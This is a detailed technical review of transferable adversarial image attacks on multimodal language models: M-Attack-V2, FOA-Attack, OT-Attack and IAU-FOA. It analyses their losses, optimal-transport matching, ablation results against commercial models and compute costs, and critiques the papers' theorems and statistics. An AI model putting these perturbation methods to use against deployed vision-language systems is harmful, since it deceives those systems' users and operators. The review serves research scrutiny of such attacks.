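M-Attack-V2 replaces large random crops of the target with small changes to several related pictures, a technique that the team calls auxiliary target alignment. Before the attack starts, it searches COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, for the P pictures whose CLIP features are closest to the target's. The main experiments use two. In each round, the attack applies mild crops, flips and rotations to these pictures and to the target. The loss for each source crop is then:

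L( f(T(x + δ)), y₀ ) + (λ/P) · Σₚ L( f(T(x + δ)), yₚ ),

where y₀ is the feature of the target, yₚ is the feature of auxiliary picture p, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

If L is the negative cosine similarity, the inner products in this formula combine into a single inner product with a weighted sum of the target and its neighbours, so the attack aims at a blend of them. With the λ of 0.3 used in the main experiments, the target contributes about 77% of the weight and each of the two auxiliary images about 11.5%. If the target shows a dog on a beach, the neighbours might be other dogs on other beaches, and blending them would weaken details found only in the original photograph. The blend might well transfer better, since different encoders are more likely to represent the general scene similarly than one photograph's details.

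The second theorem in *Pushing the Frontier* doesn't address this possibility. It concerns drift, the average distance between the feature that the attack aims at in a round and the feature of the original target. It makes three assumptions:

- Changing an image by some distance in pixel space changes its feature by at most a constant C times that distance.
- The random transformations change an image by at most α on average in M-Attack, and by a much smaller α′ in M-Attack-V2.
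- The features of the auxiliary pictures are on average no more than d away from the target's.

Therefore, the drift is at most Cα for M-Attack's target crops and at most Cα′ + d for M-Attack-V2's auxiliary images.

These are upper limits, so we can't tell from them which actual drift is smaller. M-Attack-V2's limit is itself lower only if d is less than C(α − α′), which the theorem doesn't establish. Cropping and enlarging a picture changes nearly every pixel, so α is large, but CLIP was trained on random crops and may give a crop nearly the same feature as the whole picture. The actual drift of M-Attack's target could therefore be far below Cα. If the features have length one, no drift can exceed 2, so any limit above that is uninformative.

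Leaving the target whole and using no auxiliary pictures also gives zero drift. M-Attack's local-to-global variant does this, and it performed about as well as cropping the target. If auxiliary pictures improve transfer, it must be because some movement away from the exact target is useful, and the theorem does not show which movements are.

### Momentum as a memory of earlier crops

Momentum is a standard technique that replaces the current gradient with a running average of past gradients. In round i, the attack updates:

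mᵢ = β · mᵢ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gᵢ.

The team uses the usual momentum formula but calls it patch momentum to reflect how they interpret it. For a single pixel, the running average contains the gradient of every earlier crop that included the pixel, and a gradient from j rounds ago has a weight proportional to βʲ. With β = 0.9, the weight halves about every seven rounds.

This matters most for pixels near the corners, which few crops include. M-Attack updates a given corner only about once every 50 rounds, but with ten crops per round it would be updated about once every five or six. Momentum carries part of each gradient into the rounds between those updates.

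M-Attack-V2 combines momentum with a feature of Adam, a popular optimiser for training neural networks. It also keeps a running average v of the squared gradients and moves each colour value in proportion to m/√v instead of by a fixed amount. This reduces the influence of isolated spikes and gives rare visits a longer effect. Late in the attack, if a value with no earlier gradient is visited once and then not again for many rounds, it moves roughly ten steps in total, compared with one step under M-Attack's rule. The limit ε still applies.

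Momentum also reduces random variation, perhaps more than averaging ten crops does. If successive gradients were independent and had the same expected value, a running average with β = 0.9 would have (1 − β)/(1 + β), or about 5%, of the variance of a single gradient. Averaging ten crops would leave 10%. But the older gradients in the running average were computed on earlier versions of the perturbation, whereas all ten crops in a round use the current one. If variance were all that mattered, an attack with momentum should lose little by using one crop per round.

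### What each component contributes

The team removed components one at a time and tested the results on GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra, two commercial models from OpenAI. Every version used the revised set of surrogate encoders. These are the attack success rates at 0.3:

| Version of the attack | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full M-Attack-V2 | 58% | 68% |
| One crop per round | 44% | 57% |
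| One crop per round, no auxiliary targets | 32% | 49% |
| No momentum | 46% | 70% |

Going back to one crop lowered the result by 14 percentage points on Luna and 11 on Astra, even though those versions kept momentum. Also removing the auxiliary targets lowered it by another 12 points on Luna and 8 on Astra. Without momentum, the result was 12 points worse on Luna and 2 points better on Astra.

Other results in the same paper suggest caution about differences of this size. For the full attack at what appear to be the same settings, the team reports 58%, 72% and 76% on Luna in different experiments, and between 60% and 69% on Astra. The spread on Luna is larger than the effect of removing any one component in the table. Each rate comes from only 100 image pairs, and the team used default sampling, so a model's answers can vary from one query to the next. Removing multi-crop averaging and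 auxiliary targets together had a large enough effect on both models that at least one of these components probably helps. The evidence for momentum by itself is much weaker.

An earlier test of the update rule gives a similar picture. It compared M-Attack's signed steps, signed steps with momentum, and the Adam version:

| Update rule | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed steps | 98% | 46% | 90% |
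| Signed steps with momentum | 96% | 57% | 87% |
| Adam | 99% | 67% | 97% |

Adding momentum to the signed steps gained 11 points on Claude 3.7 but lost two or three on the other two models. The Adam version did best on all three, so how the attack scales its steps may matter as much as averaging gradients over earlier crops.

Using more crops brought modest gains. Going from five crops to 40 raised the success rate from 62% to 70% on Astra and from 60% to 70% on GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model. Luna showed no consistent trend. The optimisation on the surrogates converged only slightly faster with 100 crops than with ten. Varying the number of auxiliary pictures from one to five made little difference.

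### The cost of a round

When both attacks run for 300 rounds, M-Attack-V2 uses much more computation than its predecessor, M-Attack. M-Attack-V2 computes 3,000 crop gradients on each of four surrogate encoders, while M-Attack computes 300 on each of three. The ablation doesn't equalize computation either, since the version with one crop per round does about a tenth of the work on source crops.

The team's formula for compute counts a forward pass through an encoder as one unit and a backward pass as two. Per encoder and round, M-Attack takes 3 units and M-Attack-V2 takes K(3 + P), where K is the number of crops and P is the number of auxiliary pictures. With ten crops and two auxiliary pictures, M-Attack-V2 takes 50 units, about 17 times as many as M-Attack. The formula counts the auxiliary pictures again for every crop. Since all the crops in a round share them, an attacker could process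 them once, which would reduce the total to 3K + P = 32 units, or about 11 times M-Attack's.

The paper reports a much smaller difference in running time, but for two crops per round rather than the ten used in the main experiments. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, M-Attack took 22.0 seconds per image and M-Attack-V2 took 24.1. A graphics card can process several crops in parallel, so ten crops need not take five times as long as two, and we can't work out the ten-crop time from these figures.

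M-Attack-V2 with 100 rounds did better than M-Attack with 500 on all three of the main victim models. This is the best evidence that the improvement isn't just due to extra computation, but M-Attack-V2 still used more computation in this comparison. Its 100 rounds of ten crops on four encoders require 4,000 gradient computations, compared with 1,500 for M-Attack's 500 rounds of one crop on three encoders. A fairer test would use the same encoders and update rule for both, and run the single-crop attack for ten times as many rounds.

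Li and colleagues found that 200 extra rounds improved M-Attack's results on Gemini and Claude by about 10%. But more computation isn't enough by itself. SSA-CWA took 546 seconds per image in the same timing test and transferred much less well than either version of M-Attack.

Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, made a more controlled comparison. They ran M-Attack-V2 and two rival attacks with the same three surrogate encoders and plotted success against the total arithmetic operations per attack. They also trained a network, SPARK, to produce a starting perturbation from the source and target images. With 300 rounds of optimisation in both cases, starting from SPARK's output instead of random noise raised M-Attack-V2's success rate by 15.3 percentage points, averaged over six open models.

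Such a large gain suggests that 300 rounds from a random start leave M-Attack-V2 well short of what it can reach. SPARK's training also matched features from inner layers of the encoders, so its starting point may contain information that M-Attack-V2's objective doesn't use. But Shahgir and colleagues note that, in earlier work on similar attacks, success rates only begin to level off at around 300 rounds and can still be rising after 1,000. So at 300 rounds, an attack that does ten times as much computation per round has an advantage even if its gradients are no better per unit of computation.

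## Matching patch features by optimal transport

Both versions of M-Attack compare only global features. FOA-Attack (feature optimal alignment; Jia et al., NeurIPS 2025) adds patch tokens to the objective. It groups each image's tokens into a few clusters and uses optimal transport to decide which source clusters should resemble which target clusters.

FOA-Attack transfers better than M-Attack, but it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from optimal transport. FOA-Attack also retries images on which its first attempt failed, and the published tests don't separate the effects of the two.

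### Which patch should match which

ViT-B/16 turns a source image and a target image into 196 patch tokens each. An attack needs a rule for pairing the tokens before it can compare the two sets.

The simplest rule pairs tokens by position, top left with top left and so on. This makes the attack copy the target's layout as well as its content. If the target has a dog in the bottom left corner, only the source's bottom left corner can become more like a dog, even if another part of the picture would be easier to change. A caption that mentions a dog rarely depends on which corner the dog is in. Random crops make the rule worse, because the same position in two independent crops can come from different places in the two pictures.

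Another option is to pair each source token with the most similar target token, but then many source tokens can be paired with the same target token. If half of the source is pale wall and the target has a large pale sky, all the wall tokens may be paired with the sky, and perhaps no source token with the dog.

An attack could also average the similarity over all possible pairs instead of choosing among them, but this amounts to comparing one average vector per image, as in the earlier calculation for random crops.

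Like the nearest-neighbour rule, optimal transport favours similar pairs, but it also requires every part of the target to receive a fixed share of the matching.

### The cheapest plan

The French mathematician Gaspard Monge first studied optimal transport in the eighteenth century, as the problem of moving material at the lowest total cost. Here the "material" is an amount of matching, called mass. Each source feature a has a mass pₐ to send and each target feature b has a mass q_b to receive, and both sets of masses add up to 1. These fixed totals are the marginals. The cost matrix C lists how dissimilar each source feature is to each target feature, and the transport plan π lists how much mass goes from each one to each other one. The best plan solves:

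minimise over π:  Σ C_ab · π_ab,  subject to Σ_b π_ab = pₐ for every a, Σ_a π_ab = q_b for every b, and π_ab ≥ 0.

Suppose each image has two clusters, each with half of the mass, and the costs are:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Source 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Target 1 is the closest match for both source clusters, so the nearest-neighbour rule sends both there, at an average cost of 0.25, and nothing in the source moves towards target 2. Under optimal transport, each target cluster must receive exactly half of the mass. Pairing 1 with 1 and 2 with 2 costs 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40, while the opposite pairing costs 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. The best plan is therefore the first pairing, which gives source 2 a worse match but makes the attack cover the whole target.

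The direction of the nearest-neighbour rule matters in this example. Matching each target cluster to its closest source cluster instead would pair target 1 with source 1 and target 2 with source 2, as optimal transport does. Reversing the rule doesn't solve the problem in general, since several target clusters could then be matched to the same source cluster. But the reversed rule would take little compute to test against optimal transport, and FOA-Attack's ablation doesn't include it.

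### Smoothing the plan

Exact optimal transport has an awkward property for an attack that follows gradients. As the costs change, the best plan stays the same until another one becomes cheaper, and then it jumps. The usual remedy is to add an entropy term, which rewards plans that spread their mass:

minimise over π:  Σ C_ab · π_ab + λ · Σ π_ab · log π_ab,  with the same marginals.

The smoothing parameter λ sets how strongly the mass spreads. The solution has the form π_ab = uₐ · exp(−C_ab/λ) · v_b, where u and v are scaling factors that make the totals come out right. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds them by correcting the source totals and the target totals in turn. For n clusters of equal mass on each side, it repeats:

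uₐ ← (1/n) / Σ_b exp(−C_ab/λ) · v_b,

v_b ← (1/n) / Σ_a exp(−C_ab/λ) · uₐ.

In the example, suppose λ = 0.1 and both values of v start at 1. After one pair of updates, each target cluster receives its half, but source 1 sends only 0.28 and source 2 sends 0.72. After three pairs, they send 0.47 and 0.53. The plan converges to about 0.41 on each diagonal entry and 0.09 on each of the others.

| Pairing | Source 1 to target 1 | Source 1 to target 2 | Source 2 to target 1 | Source 2 to target 2 | Cost |
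|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| All pairs equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| Exact optimal transport | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Sinkhorn, λ = 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

With λ = 0.02, the Sinkhorn plan would be almost identical to the exact one. With λ = 1, it would put only 0.27 on each diagonal entry, which is close to spreading the weight equally over all pairs.

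The plan depends on how large the cost differences are relative to λ. In the example, the two off-diagonal costs add up to 0.3 more than the two diagonal ones. If the difference were only 0.05, the plan at λ = 0.1 would put 0.28 on each diagonal entry and 0.22 on each off-diagonal entry. A transport loss can therefore come close to a comparison of averages if an encoder gives the clusters similar features.

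### An earlier use, with pictures and captions

Two years before FOA-Attack, *OT-Attack* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2023) used the same calculation to pair altered copies of a picture with captions. It attacked retrieval, in which a model finds the caption for a picture or the picture for a caption. The attack was untargeted, so it only had to prevent the model from finding the correct match.

OT-Attack builds on the Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA), which makes several resized copies of the picture and pushes all of them away from all of its captions equally. But a copy that enlarges one part of the scene may fit one caption well and the others badly, so averaging over every pair dilutes the good match. OT-Attack instead sets the cost of each pair to 1 minus its similarity, solves for the transport plan with up to 100 Sinkhorn iterations, and changes the picture to raise the total cost. The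 plan puts most of its weight on the pairs that fit best, so the attack pushes hardest on those.

With a perturbation budget of 2 and one changed word per caption, the gain depended heavily on the models involved. On 1,000 pictures from Flickr30K, a public set of captioned photographs, these are the success rates for finding captions from pictures:

| Surrogate | Victim | SGA | OT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
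| ALBEF | TCL | 45.4% | 52.4% |
| TCL | ALBEF | 48.9% | 57.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ALBEF | 13.4% | 14.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | TCL | 16.2% | 16.6% |
| ALBEF | ALBEF | 97.2% | 95.9% |

ALBEF and TCL are closely related models with the same kinds of encoder but different training objectives. OT-Attack gained seven or eight points in attacks between those two, but less than one point in attacks from CLIP to either of them. In the last row, where the surrogate is also the victim, OT-Attack did slightly worse, which fits the claim that it overfits less.

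However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimal transport, because the two attacks also used different sets of image copies. Han and colleagues ran SGA with the five image sizes from its original paper, but gave OT-Attack six sizes and horizontal flips. They argue that extra copies make SGA overfit, and their chart does show its success rising and then falling as the number of copies grows. They also tested OT-Attack on GPT-4 and Bing Chat at a budget of 16, but published only example answers, without a success rate.

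The paper incorrectly states that a higher λ brings the result closer to exact transport. In its formula, exp(−C/λ), a higher λ moves the result further from exact transport.

OT-Attack represents each copy of the picture with a single feature vector. FOA-Attack instead applies optimal transport to patch features within the image. It also lowers the transport cost, which OT-Attack raises, so that the source moves towards the target.

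### One round of FOA-Attack

FOA-Attack keeps M-Attack's random crops, its three CLIP encoders, its budget of 16 and its 300 rounds of signed steps. For each encoder, Jia and colleagues combine two losses. The global loss is M-Attack's objective written as a distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two global features. The local loss takes four steps:

1. The encoder computes the patch tokens of the perturbed image and of the target.
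2. K-means clustering reduces each set to n centres. It assigns every token to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats.
3. The attack computes the cost of each pair of centres as 1 minus their cosine similarity, then finds a transport plan π with the Sinkhorn algorithm at λ = 0.1.
4. The local loss is the total cost of the plan, Σ C_ab · π_ab.

The loss for that encoder is the global loss plus 0.2 times the local loss. The attack then adds up the three encoders' losses, with weights that depend on how quickly each one is falling.

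Jia and colleagues cluster the tokens because neighbouring patches often carry much the same information. Clustering also reduces the transport problem from 38,416 pairs of tokens (196 × 196) to nine pairs of cluster centres when each image has three. The number of centres per image starts at three and rises to five if the attack fails.

Three centres are a coarse summary, though, because on ViT-B/16 each one averages about 65 tokens, or a third of the picture. If the target shows a child eating cake in a kitchen, the child, the cake and the table could easily end up in one cluster. This part of the loss compares three broad regions with three others, which is much closer to comparing global features than individual patches, although the paper calls it "fine-grained".

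The printed formulas are also inconsistent about the total mass of the transport plan. The constraints make every row and column add up to 1, which gives a total of n, but the Sinkhorn updates use 1/n, which gives a total of 1. The two plans differ only in scale, so the local loss would be n times as large under the printed constraints. A weight of 0.2 would then act like 0.6 with three centres and 1.0 with five. A total of 1 is more likely, because the paper's algorithm also uses these updates. The local loss is then a weighted average of cosine distances, on the same scale as the global loss, and a weight of 0.2 gives it a sixth of the total weight. When Jia and colleagues varied the weight, 0.2 did best on both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

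The algorithm is also inconsistent. It takes the global features from the random crops but the patch tokens from the uncropped images, and then computes the gradient with respect to the crop. If implemented as written, the local loss would have no effect on the perturbation because it doesn't depend on the crop. In practice, the attack must either take the tokens from the crops or backpropagate to the full image. The choice matters because cropping the source accounted for nearly all of M-Attack's success, and a local loss on the uncropped image would lack the protection against overfitting that cropping provides.

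### From the plan back to the pixels

The local loss is computed with K-means and the Sinkhorn algorithm, both of which are awkward to differentiate. Jia and colleagues don't say how FOA-Attack handles either.

For K-means, the natural approach is to hold the assignment of tokens to clusters fixed within a round. A tiny change to the image almost never moves a token from one cluster to another, so the assignment has a derivative of zero nearly everywhere. Each centre is then just the average of its tokens. If cluster k has n_k tokens, each of them gets 1/n_k of the centre's gradient:

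gradient for a token = (1/n_k) × gradient for the centre.

The gradient continues from the tokens through the encoder's layers to the pixels. Because of self-attention, the gradient from the cluster that contains the sky can change pixels anywhere in the crop. In the next round, the attack clusters the new tokens and computes a new transport plan.

Since every cluster has the same mass, 1/n, a small cluster counts as much as a large one. Suppose the 196 tokens fall into clusters of 150, 40 and 6. All else being equal, each token in the smallest cluster is pulled 25 times as strongly as each token in the largest. This keeps a large background from outweighing a small object, but it gives the same advantage to six odd tokens that mean nothing.

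*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan more clearly. Its follow-up attack, IAU-FOA, treats the plan as a fixed set of weights and computes gradients only through the similarities. In the worked example, with Sinkhorn at λ = 0.1, each diagonal pair would have a weight of 0.41 and each of the others 0.09. If the attack also differentiated through the plan, the effective weights would be 0.52 and −0.02, so it would slightly push the mismatched pairs apart. FOA-Attack could have used either version.

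With a fixed plan and centres scaled to length one, the local loss pulls source centre a towards the blend Σ_b π_ab · y_b, where y_b is target centre b. In the example, it pulls source centre 1 towards a blend of 82% target centre 1 and 18% target centre 2, and source centre 2 towards the reverse. Unlike M-Attack, FOA-Attack can therefore pull different parts of the source towards different content, such as a dog in one region and a ball in another.

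### A theorem about transfer

In the IAU-FOA paper, Jia and colleagues also prove a result about ordinary transport with equal masses, which FOA-Attack uses. They compare its gradient with the one from pairing every cluster equally with every other, to see which is more useful against a different model.

The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- Each source cluster has one correct target cluster, no two share the same one, and every wrong choice costs at least Δ more.
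- On the victim model, making a correct pair more similar helps the attack by an amount A, and making a wrong pair more similar hurts it by an amount B, give or take an error of at most ξ.

From the first assumption, it follows that Sinkhorn puts at most λ · log(K)/Δ of its mass on wrong pairs, where K is the number of clusters and the logarithm is natural. Pairing everything equally puts 1 − 1/K of the mass on wrong pairs. Adding the second assumption, the transport gradient agrees with the victim's own gradient better than the equal-pairing gradient does, by at least:

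(A + B) · (1 − 1/K − λ · log(K)/Δ) − 2ξ.

If this is positive, one small enough gradient step brings the victim model closer to the target with transport than with equal pairing.

At λ = 0.1 and with no error, the cost gap Δ must exceed about 0.16 for three clusters, 0.20 for five and 0.26 for ten. Those are big differences for cosine similarities, which can't exceed 1. It's also doubtful that correct pairs exist when the source and target are unrelated photographs. A picture of a harbour has no region that naturally corresponds to a birthday cake, and the lowest-cost pairing at the start of an attack may reflect only similar colours or textures.

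Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem is not a reason to prefer optimal transport to the nearest-neighbour rule. If every wrong pairing has a higher transport cost than the correct one, each source cluster's nearest neighbour is its correct partner. The nearest-neighbour rule would then put no mass on wrong pairs, while Sinkhorn would still put some there. Optimal transport is most useful when two source clusters have the same nearest target, as in the worked example, but the first assumption excludes that case.

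The link to transfer rests mostly on the second assumption, that improving a correct match on the surrogate also helps on the victim model. This assumes what an attacker needs to find out. The result is best read as a statement about pairing, namely that an attack should concentrate on correct matches if they transfer and wrong ones don't.

### What the local loss adds

Jia and colleagues removed one part of FOA-Attack at a time and tested each version on 100 images. They report the attack success rate at a threshold of 0.5, which is stricter than M-Attack's 0.3.

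| Version | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full FOA-Attack | 81% | 16% |
| No global loss | 78% | 14% |
| No local loss | 76% | 12% |
| Equal weights for the encoders | 79% | 13% |
| M-Attack | 73% | 10% |

Removing the local loss lowered the success rate by five points on GPT-4o and four on Claude 3.5, more than removing any other part. But with 100 images, a success rate near 80% has a standard error of about four points, so a difference of five could easily be due to chance.

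Testing both versions on the same images makes the comparison more precise than that standard error suggests, because only images on which the two versions differ count towards it. But a difference of five images is too small to rule out chance. The evidence is strongest if the full attack succeeded on five images where the reduced one failed, and the reverse never happened. Even then, a difference at least that lopsided, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in 16. If the two versions also differed on other images, with those differences cancelling out, the evidence is weaker.

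Each loss alone also does nearly as well as the two together. On GPT-4o, the local loss reached 78% and the global loss 76%. So three to five cluster averages seem to contain enough information about the target for a successful attack, but much of that information must also be in the global feature.

The evidence that FOA-Attack improves on M-Attack is much stronger for the method as a whole. On 1,000 image pairs, FOA-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 75.1% against M-Attack's 60.3%, and each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. FOA-Attack also stayed ahead at every other threshold that Jia and colleagues tried. The gap reflects the combined effect of the local loss, the encoder weights and the extra attempts.

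### The second attempt

Jia and colleagues describe the rising number of centres as a "progressive strategy" for images of varying complexity. If the attack fails with three centres, it runs again with five. They tested longer sequences as well, on 100 images:

| Attack | Minutes | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 90 | 73% | 10% |
| FOA-Attack, 3 centres | 113 | 76% | 12% |
| 3, then 5 | 217 | 81% | 16% |
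| 3, 5, then 8 | 315 | 83% | 17% |
| 3, 5, 8, then 10 | 410 | 84% | 18% |

The main experiments use three centres and then five. With a single attempt at three centres, FOA-Attack scored 76% on GPT-4o and 12% on Claude 3.5. These rates match those in the ablation without any local loss, and the average similarity scores are identical on GPT-4o and 0.01 apart on Claude 3.5.

Jia and colleagues don't say whether the version without a local loss also had a second attempt, and the interpretation of this result depends on that. This version has no clusters, so there is no number of centres to raise, and it may well have run only once. In that case, a single run with optimal transport did no better than a single run without it, and the five-point gain appeared only with the second attempt. If the version without a local loss also ran twice, the ablation is a fair comparison and the local loss may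 be worth about five points.

They also don't say on which model the attack has to fail before it runs again, but the running times suggest it isn't GPT-4o. If one attempt on 100 images takes 113 minutes, each image takes about 1.13 minutes. The attack had failed on GPT-4o for 24 images after the first attempt, so repeating only those would have added about 27 minutes, but the second attempt added 104.

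Failures on Claude 3.5 fit the added time much better. The attack had failed on 88, 84 and 83 images before the three later attempts, and rerunning only those images should have added 99, 95 and 94 minutes. The actual increases were 104, 98 and 95 minutes. Repeating all 100 images would have added at least 113 minutes each time. The most likely explanation is that the attack ran again on every image that had failed on Claude 3.5, or on at least one of the models tested. This inference assumes that the times cover only the attack's own computation and grow in proportion to the number of images.

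If the attacker uses a victim model to choose which images get another attempt, they have to send it the result of the first attempt, read the answer and judge whether it matches the target. This takes far fewer queries than estimating a gradient, but it's no longer a pure transfer attack. A rule based on the surrogates or on an open vision-language model would avoid these queries, but Jia and colleagues don't describe one.

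Jia and colleagues report no version of M-Attack that retries after a failure, and its 90 minutes are less than the time FOA-Attack needs for one attempt. M-Attack draws its crops at random, so a second run would produce a different perturbation and might succeed where the first failed.

FOA-Attack's second attempt on GPT-4o succeeded on 5 of the 24 images where its first had failed, or 21%. If a second run of M-Attack succeeded on the same share of its 27 failures, its rate would rise from 73% to roughly 79%, just below FOA-Attack's 81%. On the 1,000 pairs, the same share would raise M-Attack from 60% to about 69%, still well short of FOA-Attack's 75%. But nobody has measured M-Attack's own share. If its attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed on every image, a second one would raise the 60% to 84%. The true figure is probably far lower, because some images are harder than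 others.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests a different attack on newer models, and its figures suggest that running an attack longer has limited value. Going from 300 to 500 rounds raised the average success rate on three commercial models from 60.0% to 62.3%. FOA-Attack gained more from its second attempt, but a longer run continues with the same perturbation, while a new run can arrive at a different one. A fair test of FOA-Attack would give M-Attack a second run under the same rule, or allow each attack only one.

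In IAU-FOA, Jia and colleagues fix the number of cluster centres at ten for the whole attack instead of increasing it. They give the local loss a weight of 2.0, ten times the value that worked best in FOA-Attack. They also use five surrogate encoders instead of three and change how the transport treats clusters that have no good match.

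## Transport that may leave regions unmatched

The fixed totals in FOA-Attack's transport plan make the matching cover the whole target, but they also force matches between unrelated regions. If the source is a harbour and the target is a birthday cake, a cluster of masts and rigging must still send all of its mass to some part of the cake image. The attack might then pull the masts towards the tablecloth only because one encoder gives the two slightly similar features.

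The follow-up attack, IAU-FOA, lets a cluster without a good match transport less mass. Jia and colleagues argue that forced matches steer the perturbation towards coincidences in the surrogate encoders that other models don't share. This is plausible, but their ablations give little sign that forced matches weaken the attack much. The larger gains come from the local loss as a whole and from averaging gradients over recoloured copies of the image.

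### Penalties instead of fixed totals

Unbalanced optimal transport replaces the fixed totals with a penalty for departing from them. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport, from Theory to Numerics* (Séjourné, Peyré and Vialard, 2022) illustrates the difference with two clouds of points. Four groups in each cloud lie close to a counterpart in the other, while a fifth lies far from everything. Unbalanced transport leaves out the two distant groups, which balanced transport connects.

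Other work on images relaxes the totals for similar reasons. *Bridging Vision and Language Concepts through Optimal Transport Semantic Flow* (2026) matches clusters of patches to concepts in text and lets background regions go unmatched because they often correspond to no concept.

IAU-FOA uses a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a cluster should send or receive mass y but actually handles x, the penalty is proportional to:

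d(x | y) = x · log(x/y) − x + y.

This is zero when x equals y and grows as they move apart. As an illustration, take two clusters that can only match each other, with an intended mass of 0.5 and a cost of 0.8. Both pay the penalty, with weight ρ, so moving mass m costs 0.8m + 2ρ · d(m | 0.5) in total. The cheapest choice is:

m = 0.5 · exp(−0.8 / (2ρ)).

At ρ = 1, the plan moves a mass of 0.34 instead of the intended 0.5. At ρ = 0.1, it moves only 0.01, so the poor match has little effect on the image. A very large ρ recovers balanced transport.

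### How IAU-FOA sets the penalties

IAU-FOA gives each source cluster its own penalty weight, based on how well the cluster matches its best counterpart in the target. With S_ab as the cosine similarity between source cluster a and target cluster b, the confidence and the penalty weight are:

r_a = the largest S_ab over all b, or 0 if that is negative,

ρ_a = ρ · r_a / (average of r over the source clusters).

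The base weight ρ is 0.2. A cluster with above-average confidence pays more for missing its total, and one with below-average confidence pays less. Every target cluster has the same weight, ρ. The transport plan π then solves:

minimise over π ≥ 0:  Σ C_ab · π_ab + λ · Σ π_ab · (log π_ab − 1) + Σ_a ρ_a · d(Σ_b π_ab | 1/n) + ρ · Σ_b d(Σ_a π_ab | 1/n).

The first two terms are the matching cost and the smoothing from ordinary Sinkhorn transport, with λ = 0.1 as before. The others are the penalties on the source and target sides.

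The solver needs only a small change to the Sinkhorn algorithm, which is to raise each correction to a power:

v_b ← [ (1/n) / Σ_a exp(−C_ab/λ) · u_a ]^(ρ/(ρ + λ)),

u_a ← [ (1/n) / Σ_b exp(−C_ab/λ) · v_b ]^(ρ_a/(ρ_a + λ)).

*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives an update of the same form for KL penalties in general. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary algorithm, which corrects each total in full. If the exponent is 0, the scaling factor stays at 1 and the intended total has no effect. IAU-FOA's target-side exponent is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds. The solver runs for at most 100 rounds.

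Before computing the local loss, IAU-FOA rescales the plan so that its total mass is 1. The single pair above is therefore a misleading example of the attack, because rescaling would give that pair all of the weight, however little mass it moved. The method has an effect only when the plan includes both a poor match and a better one. The table adds a second isolated pair with a cost of 0.2 and uses IAU-FOA's values of ρ and λ.

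| Transport | Mass moved by the good pair | Mass moved by the poor pair | Poor pair's weight after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Unbalanced, same penalty for both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 23% |
| Unbalanced, penalty set by confidence | 0.40 | 0.07 | 15% |

Relaxing the totals accounts for most of the reduction, and the confidence rule adds a little more. Because of the rescaling, IAU-FOA can shift weight between pairs but can't reduce the overall weight of the local loss. The local loss therefore keeps its full weight even if every match is poor, as may well be the case early in an attack on two unrelated photographs.

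### What the attack may stop copying

Relaxing the totals also weakens the main argument for optimal transport, that it covers the whole target. In the previous section's worked example, both source clusters were closest to target 1, but balanced transport still gave target 2 half the mass. With IAU-FOA's settings, target 2 would get only about 21%.

This could work against the attacker. If the target shows a dog and nothing in the source resembles one, the dog's cluster has low similarity to every source cluster. It is then a poor match by IAU-FOA's measure, even though the dog is the content the attacker most needs to add. The global loss still pulls towards the dog, but the local loss does so less strongly.

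Relaxing the totals for only one image might avoid the problem. *Gromov Wasserstein Optimal Transport for Semantic Correspondences* (2026) does this when matching patches between photographs, because objects differ in scale and some regions are visible in only one picture. An attack could keep the target's totals fixed and let only the source's regions go unmatched. IAU-FOA relaxes both sides, and its ablations don't test this alternative.

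The value of ρ controls the trade-off. Séjourné and colleagues show in a toy problem that if ρ is too small, the transported mass shrinks and drifts from its original position. In a learned feature space, they say, the right value is hard to interpret and has to be found by trial and error. Jia and colleagues compared the success rates of four values on the commercial victim models, which an attacker without access to a victim couldn't do.

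### What the theory covers

The theorem in the previous section compares balanced transport with equal pairing, so it doesn't justify relaxing the totals. It also assumes that every source cluster has a correct partner in the target, which excludes the clusters that unbalanced transport is meant to handle.

In the appendix, Jia and colleagues explain that the advantage of balanced transport may not survive the attack's signed steps. Taking signs can change the direction of a step, and making the step smaller doesn't necessarily help, because the resulting error can shrink at the same rate as the advantage. They derive an extra condition under which transport keeps its advantage.

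Jia and colleagues also construct a small example in which transport beats equal pairing. The perturbation is a single number t, and there are two clusters on each side. Raising t makes the correct pairs more similar, but it makes the wrong pairs less similar twice as fast. Equal pairing averages the two effects and so lowers t. Transport puts nearly all its mass on the correct pairs and so raises t, which helps on the model standing in for the victim. Jia and colleagues present this as proof that such cases exist and don't claim that real models behave this way.

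### Averaging over recoloured copies

The second addition is a colour augmentation unrelated to transport. In each round, IAU-FOA makes five copies of the perturbed image and multiplies their colour values by ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4 respectively. It then multiplies the red, green and blue channels of each copy by separate random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, which imitates a change in white balance. The attack computes a gradient for each copy, averages the five, and takes one signed step.

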